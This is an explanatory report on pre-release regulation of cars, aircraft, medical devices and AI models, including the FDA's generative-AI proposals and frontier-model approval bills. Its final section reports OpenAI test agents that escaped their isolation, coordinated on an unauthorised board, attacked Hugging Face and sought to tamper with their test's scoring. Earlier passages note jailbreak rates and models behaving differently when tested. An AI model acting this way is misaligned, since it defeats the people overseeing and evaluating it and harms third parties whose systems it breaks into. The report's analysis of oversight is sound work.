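RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran with different assumptions.

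The early cars contribute little to that total. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024. If cars that were 10% safer drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 39 deaths a year. In the model, much better cars save most of the lives decades later, so the result depends on early sales making the cars improve sooner. Waymo's record suggests that a company can also learn a great deal from a few thousand cars it owns and supervises.

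The model also assumes that the cars are 10% safer at launch. Cars would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate, by the arithmetic in Kalra's earlier paper. If regulators were wrong and the cars were 10% more dangerous, the same 1% of miles would cause about 39 extra deaths a year. Kalra concluded that the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", partly because a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. RAND discloses that her husband ran a driverless vehicle start-up, and says that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

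Airbags saved lives before they were perfect. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 Americans by the start of 2009 and that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 between 1975 and 2017. Many of the people killed were children or small adults. The official crash test had led makers to use airbags forceful enough to stop an unbelted adult man, and in 1997 NHTSA changed the test so that makers could use weaker ones. Waiting for a harmless airbag would have caused far more deaths than it avoided, but testing with smaller dummies from the start would probably have prevented many of the 320 deaths.

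### Three products that passed

A product can pass strict checks before release and still kill people. The following cases show where the checks were weak. They are well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to stalling. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

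The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented this. But Boeing had graded a false activation in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more control over the tail and left it out of the pilots' manuals. The software met its requirements, but those requirements were wrong because they were based on the wrong grade.

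The FAA could have challenged the grade, but it had delegated most of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, and its own specialists didn't fully understand the more powerful version of MCAS. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft seems close to stalling, and can't overpower the pilot. A 2020 law requires makers to tell the FAA about such systems and limits what the agency can delegate.

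In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by a Johnson & Johnson company, as equivalent to hips already on sale, without requiring a trial on patients. Its metal ball turned in a metal cup, and in many patients the wear released particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Researchers later traced the chain of equivalence claims behind the clearance back to metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned decades earlier because too many failed.

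Metal-on-metal total hips were in class III, but because the type predated the 1976 device law, makers could use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. National registries, which record every hip operation and any repeat surgery, exposed the problem. In Britain, about one patient in eight needed the ASR hip replaced within five years. Its maker recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and makers stopped selling them in the United States.

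Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 after trials in several thousand patients. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people found four to five times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA had little power to order another trial or a new warning, and it negotiated with Merck over the label until 2002.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when a trial for another use showed that patients taking it had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.8 on placebo. If 1,000 people had taken each treatment for six months, researchers would have expected about seven or eight events on Vioxx and four on placebo, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trials before approval were therefore poorly suited to detecting this harm, and the main failure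 was the slow response to the warning in 2000. By 2004 about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require further studies and new warnings after approval, and told it to build a system that searches medical records for signs of harm.

### A hospital tool without premarket review

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without prior FDA review.

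*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays. The program gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, well below what the company had reported. Random guessing would achieve 50%. At the alert setting the researchers tested, the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

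Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but the 0.63 already summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had relied on billing codes, which don't reliably show when a patient became ill.

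Premarket review might not have caught this. Epic had tested the program on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and the FDA has cleared many AI devices based on stored records. To catch it, reviewers would have had to question the program's definition of sepsis, as the outside researchers did three years after release.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four hospital systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When they set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37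 out of 100, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another, and a single national review could not have set one that suited them all.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

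## How are regulators certifying AI that has a defined use?

A program with only one job, such as Epic's sepsis program, is much easier to certify because a regulator can ask who will rely on it and what a wrong answer would do to a patient. But nobody wrote the rules that a learned program follows, so the regulator can't check it the way the FAA checks flight software.

### What breaks when behaviour is learned

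Suppose a carmaker requires its cars to brake for pedestrians. In conventional software, an engineer writes rules for recognising a pedestrian, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to those lines of code. To build a neural network, engineers give a training program millions of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. No line of code defines a pedestrian, so the reviewer has nothing to trace the requirement to.

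Coverage rules also lose most of their value for neural networks. A network's code is largely a loop of multiplications and additions, and it runs the same loop for every picture, so one test picture could execute every statement. Engineers would then have 100% statement coverage but almost no evidence that the car can detect pedestrians.

The training pictures partly take the place of written requirements. If they include hardly any wheelchair users, the network may fail to recognise them as pedestrians, even though no engineer decided to leave them out. A wrong label has much the same effect as a wrong requirement. Anyone reviewing the specification therefore has to review the data.

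### What replaces the link to the code

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. The European standards body EUROCAE is drafting a standard with SAE, called ED-324, which sets out a development process for learned components that engineers train and freeze before installation.

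These documents keep the usual hazard analysis but replace the link from requirement to code with a defined operating domain, data requirements, statistical performance and monitoring during use.

For the pedestrian detector, engineers might define the domain as city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in any weather except snow. They then specify what the data must contain, how accurate the labels must be, and how to keep test pictures separate from training pictures. Next they set a target, such as missing at most one in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent examples without a miss would support that target with 95% confidence.

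A detector can work well on average but badly in the dark. Four levels of light and five kinds of weather make 20 combinations, and testing them all to the same standard takes 60,000 examples in total. Three more factors with four values each, such as clothing or road type, would raise that to 3.84 million. Engineers therefore have to justify which combinations they test thoroughly, and the reviewer has to judge their reasons.

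The last safeguard is a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the car is driving. It might detect that the camera picture is unlike anything in the training data, or compare the network's output with radar. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 99% of those misses, the car misses one in 100,000. But if heavy rain affects both the camera and the radar, the monitor will catch far fewer of the misses in rain.

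### How critical are the functions approved so far?

Testing alone can't show that a learned component meets the standard for catastrophic failure conditions, which is a failure rate of no more than one in a billion flight hours. No aircraft maker has announced that a neural network has been certified for a function held to that standard. It is more practical to use the network's output as advice and have conventional software or a pilot limit the effects of its errors.

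Car regulators have gone further by approving a system whose failure could kill someone. In December 2021 Germany's approval authority accepted Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives by itself in slow motorway traffic and lets the driver look away until it signals them to take over. The authority approved the whole system, including its several kinds of sensor and its backup brakes and steering, rather than a neural network by itself.

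In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease from pictures of the eye without a specialist reading them. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a patient the program missed. Few AI devices have been through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review for devices.

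### The FDA's grid for generative AI

IDx-DR takes photographs of the eye as input and gives one of a few answers. Generative AI, which produces text or images, can receive almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

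The paper places each function on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, reproduces several of the FDA's examples. The table uses four of them to place a symptom checker and an autonomous prescriber, and adds a possible harm for each.

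| Function | Independence | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker recommends hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs the patient | Limited: the rash lasts longer |
| Symptom checker advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs the patient | Severe: a heart attack goes untreated |
| Prescriber orders antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Moderate in most patients, but severe if it overlooks an allergy |
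| Prescriber starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe: fatal bleeding |

A symptom checker that only talks can therefore be more dangerous than a program that prescribes on its own. The FDA also looks at an instruction's practical effect, so adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The agency would consider a realistic conversation as a whole, since one that starts with general information may end with the program telling the patient what to do. Patients may be less able than doctors to recognise a bad answer, which could move a function for patients higher on the grid.

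Missed emergencies and false alarms both matter. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use the symptom checker and ten are having heart attacks. A program that sends everyone to hospital misses none of the ten, but it causes 990 unnecessary visits, and the crowding may delay care for other patients.

### A medical exam for software

The FDA can't test every conversation an AI device might have, just as an examiner can't test a doctor on every patient. It is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on medical training. The first step is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of tests without patients. The paper lists ten elements, and the maker and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

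| Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Whether the device identifies an emergency soon enough, without raising needless alarms |
| Staying within its scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation gets it to do other things, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
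| Gathering information | Missing questions, or settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Language that patients understand, and that doesn't pressure them or encourage blind trust |
| Robustness | Different answers when testers rephrase or repeat a question |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some ages, accents, dialects or levels of literacy |
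| Acting through several steps | Safe plans, recognition of failed tools, and a person's approval before irreversible actions |

The tests apply to the finished device as patients or doctors will use it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA is seeking comments on this approach before it proposes any policy. Graders, including any language model used as a grader, should be independent of both the device maker and the company that built the underlying model. Two similar models may make the same mistake, so doctors still need to grade a sample to check the automated grades.

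After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods. Each generally involves more realistic conditions or more exposure of patients than the one before:

1. Run the device on stored information from real patients.
2. Run it alongside ordinary care, but hide its output from the people giving that care ("shadow deployment").
3. Have trained actors play patients.
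4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them at random.

A device would not necessarily go through all five. For the poison ivy adviser, stored cases might be enough. For the stroke prescriber, shadow deployment could show how often its orders differ from doctors' orders, but finding out whether patients do better on its orders would require treating some patients that way.

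When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel's consensus or with a "median clinician in practice", which is quite a different standard. A device that matches the median clinician performs worse than about half of clinicians, though it may still help a patient who has no doctor. A common error in the device would also affect every patient who uses it, rather than only one doctor's patients.

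### Should monitoring justify more uncertainty?

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release. The maker might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance.

Innolitics strongly favours relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics's clients would benefit from this change, but it is right that a study of one version doesn't test later ones. However, a rare error could harm many patients before monitoring finds it.

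Suppose people use the symptom checker 70,000 times a week and it gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses, or seven times a week. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week, and never overlook an error, would have only a 2% chance each week of seeing one of the seven. They would need about 35 weeks to have an even chance of finding any, and by then about 245 people would have received dangerous advice. They could find the problem sooner by concentrating on conversations about chest pain and other alarming symptoms. The maker would have had a 95% chance of seeing the error before release by running 30,000 simulated conversations, provided the simulated patients described their symptoms as real ones do.

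Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has already said data collected after sale can fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to accept such data in place of evidence before release. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new powers. If the agency can't compel a maker to keep monitoring a device or to withdraw one that performs badly, it would be accepting less evidence before release in return for monitoring it can't enforce.

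### When the supplier changes the model

Many companies build a medical device on a general model rented from another company. If the supplier updates that model, the device may change without its maker doing anything. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and which ones it should review. A predetermined change control plan could cover some of these changes. Makers could also ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of updates.

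Innolitics has proposed rerunning a set of tests every night. If each run used 1,000 new cases, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would be obvious the next morning. A fall to 94.5% could easily be chance, and a new error affecting one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear at all. Rerunning the same cases makes small changes easier to detect, but only changes that affect those cases.

The FDA's paper also describes a voluntary "master file", in which a model's supplier would give the FDA confidential information, such as where the training data came from, how the model fails on medical questions and how the supplier gives notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. In an interview with MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to a drug company using a capsule whose manufacturer shares the recipe with the FDA but not with the drug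 company. Approval of the device would still depend on tests of the finished product. A large supplier may see little reason to take part if medical devices bring in only a small share of its revenue.

### Objections from doctors, industry and lawyers

RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That seems right for errors in the model, which a doctor can't inspect. But hospitals control some things that affect performance, including how staff use a tool and on which patients. The American Hospital Association warned in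 comments on an earlier FDA request, reported by 24x7, that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor complex AI systems.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two makers don't place similar devices differently. It also objects to sharp lines, because a slight change in wording then brings much heavier requirements and makers design their products to stay just below the line. These demands conflict somewhat, since objective criteria usually create lines. The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks in place of claims about general "competency". This is a useful warning, because a model that passes an exam may fail a reworded question that a doctor who passed could usually handle.

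The Chamber argues that the FDA should look at what happens between a program's output and the medical action, rather than presume higher risk whenever the user is a patient. A program that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that changes tonight's insulin dose. But this comparison supports the FDA's concern as much as the Chamber's argument, because a doctor will see the questions before anyone acts on them but won't see the insulin dose before the patient takes it.

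Lawyers mostly criticise what the paper leaves out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid doesn't settle which functions count as devices, how much evidence each of its parts requires, or how it relates to the three existing device classes. Lenz points out that a maker needs requirements before it can test, and that the paper doesn't explain how to write them for a product with open-ended outputs. Without them, a maker could run all ten kinds of test and still have no agreed standard for passing. Formal guidance may take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came several years later.

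### Two ways to release before full proof

The FDA is already trying one form of early release. Its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, lets selected manufacturers supply digital health devices to patients and collect data without first getting the usual authorisation. The pilot is linked to a Medicare programme that pays for improvements in patients' health. The first participant joined in July 2026. MedTech Dive reports that participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

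Britain's National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended staged authorisation in September 2026, in which a regulator allows limited use first and wider use as the evidence improves, much as California does with robotaxis. The recommendation does not itself change the law.

Patients bear the physical risk under both arrangements. A patient who calls Limbic's agent about suicidal thoughts depends on a product the FDA has not cleared, although the company has agreed to collect data on how it performs. The maker bears some financial risk because it lacks the premarket approval that, under *Riegel*, could block a lawsuit. In a staged scheme, the regulator also takes responsibility for deciding that the evidence is good enough for the first group of patients.

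TEMPO and staged authorisation differ most in how they would end. TEMPO rests on the FDA's choice not to enforce certain requirements, so the agency can end a company's participation by enforcing them again. A company can also leave by getting ordinary authorisation. Under staged authorisation, a product that fails to produce the required evidence does not advance, and the regulator can withdraw its existing permission. If each permission also expires on a fixed date, the company has to prove its case to continue, whereas under TEMPO officials have to notice a problem and act. Either scheme would protect patients better with a stopping rule set in advance, such as a pause after two mishandled calls about suicide.

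### Medical AI outside device law

Much medical AI needs neither route. A 2016 law excludes from device rules some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying on it. The exclusion doesn't cover programs that analyse scans or advise patients. In guidance issued on 6 January 2026, the FDA read the exclusion more generously. For example, it said it would generally not enforce device rules against a program that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) argues that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting.

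The exemption depends on a doctor checking the software's reasons. A language model can produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis, and a busy doctor may accept it. The FDA also generally doesn't regulate administrative software and general wellness products. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives users wellness advice, and said it didn't need to submit the feature for review.

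Consumer chatbots fall outside medical device rules for another reason. Software is classed as a medical device based on what its maker intends it for, and the makers of general chatbots say they are not for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. A wrong answer about chest pain is as dangerous from a general chatbot as from a dedicated symptom checker, but only the maker of the symptom checker is likely to face device rules.

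States can also allow uses of AI that the FDA has not reviewed. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI autonomously renews prescriptions for drugs patients already take. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they find no errors, the AI could still make up to 12 errors per 1,000 renewals after the checks end, based on the rule of three, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

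### Is any language-model device cleared and in use?

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. But UpDoc says its app, which helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, is the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) dates the clearance, K253281, to 23 December 2025, six months before UpDoc announced it.

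The apparent contradiction comes from how UpDoc built the app. The law firm Steptoe explains that a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. A doctor sets the insulin type, limits and adjustment rules for each patient. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. It marks clinical studies as "not applicable" because the agency found the app equivalent to an older insulin-dosing system. UpDoc supplied software tests, a risk analysis and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely.

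The FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but not one in which the model decides the treatment. The device, an app, was entering its first deployments in June 2026. IntuitionLabs names Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as pilot sites.

Keeping the language model away from the dosing rules removes the most obvious danger, but others remain. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the app records a glucose reading of 150, the algorithm will follow its rules but calculate the dose from the wrong number. The FDA's summary gives no rate for such errors. UpDoc's change control plan allows new languages and voice commands without another application, as long as the dosing logic stays fixed and every test passes. None of the plan's six categories mentions replacing the language model.

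### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets common requirements for all "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval, and AI for listed uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider must manage risks, check that its data suit the purpose, keep records and technical documents, allow human oversight, and show adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also complete a conformity assessment before sale and monitor the system afterwards.

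Either an outside body or the maker carries out that assessment, depending on the system. For the program that detects brain bleeds, the notified body would check the Act's requirements as part of its ordinary device review. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants generally does its own assessment, declares that the program complies and enters it in a public database. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need assessment by a notified body. Cars and aircraft remain under their own laws, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. EASA's proposal is part of that work.

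Lawmakers postponed the obligations for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company that keeps retraining its system may lose the exemption. Once a system has passed its assessment, though, the provider can make changes it specified in advance without a new assessment.

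## Could general-purpose AI models be approved before release?

Under the AI Act, a program that ranks job applicants needs a conformity assessment, but the general-purpose model it is built on does not. Some scientists and lawmakers want to treat the most capable of these models like new drugs, so that nobody could release one until a public authority had reviewed and accepted the evidence that it is safe.

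A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. It earns more by releasing sooner, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. Some of that harm, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, could not be undone. A company that has to convince a sceptical authority before release will look harder for dangers. If every developer needs approval, careful developers don't lose customers to careless ones.

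### What the proposals would require

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a detailed approval scheme, based mostly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computation. In its application, the developer would estimate how the model's abilities should grow and describe the protections against theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to test whether the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and what safety measures had to continue afterwards. The scheme is more practical because only a few companies can afford to train such models, and they follow similar steps.

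Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a simpler proposal on a podcast on 6 October 2026. He said that a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). He guessed that things might get much worse within a year or two. He wants developers to carry the burden of proof. He does not want to halt AI, which he values for science, medicine and teaching, according to another Chinese site, 虎嗅网 (2026). A week later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that also asks for AI security breaches to be made public.

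The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) explains in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The department would also monitor the most capable systems throughout their life cycle. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

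An earlier bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the text published by U.S. Congress, a developer that deploys a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so the programme is closer to a compulsory examination than to approval. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

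### Who opposes approval, and why

Developers have argued both for and against requiring approval before release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, then told them in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 he was again among the industry leaders calling for more oversight, according to Cappelletti. Developers who oppose approval mostly argue that it would be slow, that officials lack the expertise, and that rivals abroad would not wait. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the last point some support. It predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as OpenAI's. An American authority could stop American companies from hosting an unapproved foreign model, but it could not stop people from downloading it.

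Approval would be especially hard on developers who publish their model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. They can't monitor or recall every copy, so they could not meet a requirement for safety measures after release. In a statement organised by Mozilla in 2023, many researchers argued that open models let outsiders find faults and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Both benefits are real, but people can also remove an open model's safeguards, and if someone discovers a severe danger after release, the developer can do very little about it.

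George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies tend to turn regulation to their own advantage. If approval cost $100 million per model, that would be 1% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but five years' sales for a start-up that sells $20 million. The start-up might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer rival. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely notice when they delay a useful one. Rogers's results for medical devices support both looser and stricter rules. Patent filings rose when the FDA relaxed its rules, but relaxing rules early in a technology's life can increase risk, and general-purpose AI is still young.

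In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit these models poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody could estimate the probability of some harms, and harm could spread from users to other people. Several companies may also build and deploy one model together. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules might ease some of these problems. Since then, governments have begun testing models before release, and the United States has suspended one after launch. Whether approval would now work depends on how closely these models resemble the products that regulators already approve.

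### Is there a use to judge the model by?

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition. It can approve a cancer drug that damages the heart if the patients would otherwise die, but reject a headache tablet that does the same. A general-purpose AI model is not released for one particular use. A hospital may use its explanation of a software flaw to repair a network, and a criminal may use the same explanation to break into it. For this reason, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model by itself.

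An authority could instead judge the model by what it must not do for anyone, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. Developers already use thresholds like this in their own frameworks. This approach doesn't require an intended use, but officials then have no particular benefit to weigh against the risk, and they may leave a danger off the list of things the model must not do. The authority could also approve the model for certain users with certain safeguards. Anthropic did something similar with Fable and Mythos.

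Even for an outright ban, it is hard to define which AI systems should be covered. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has force because leading models already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work. They still fail at others, so whether they met the definition would depend on which tasks officials chose and which people they compared the models with.

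### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

A language model may respond differently if someone changes the format of a question, a problem that doesn't arise when testing drugs. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of this kind switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

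Deliberate misuse creates a further problem, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Suppose one in 5,000 of the prompts an attacker might write gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who try 3,000 such prompts have a 55% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who tries 5,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then publish it. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring for misuse than for accidents.

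Outsiders may also find problems that a company's own tests did not rule out. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government suspended Fable 5 in June after researchers found ways around its safeguards. But tests before release catch some problems. IT之家 reports that by early October OpenAI had shelved its newest model because tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions.

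A bad test result can be enough to refuse approval, because one clear demonstration of a dangerous ability proves that the model has it. A good result is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have asked the question that would reveal the danger. An authority could therefore use today's tests to block models shown to be dangerous, but the tests would not justify certifying the rest as safe.

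### Does the model stay the same?

A tablet stays the same after approval, but an AI developer may retrain its model, change its standing instructions, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. If an authority had received Fable 5 on its launch date and taken 180 days to review it, the FDA's goal for premarket approval of a medical device, it would have finished on 6 December, four weeks after the release of version 5.2.

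Reviewers would not have to repeat the whole review each time a model changed. They could approve a plan for certain changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI, and repeat only the tests whose results a change might affect. But planned changes are harder to specify for a general-purpose model than for a program that detects brain bleeds, whose maker can say what a retrained version should do better. The developer of a general-purpose model may learn only after training that a new version is better at finding security holes, which is the kind of change reviewers would most want to examine.

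### Does the danger begin at release?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which led to California's lawsuit. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's technical report describes the main model involved as a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

To test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some had found ways round both limits during training in May. An internal team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an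 internal service failed on 4 July, security staff repaired it and the tests resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the earlier communication between agents or understand why it mattered.

By 8 July the agents were communicating again. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, who helped investigate (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In their written reasoning, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring.

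The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and announced it the next day. It says the incident, which it called a "warning shot", did not affect its customers' data.

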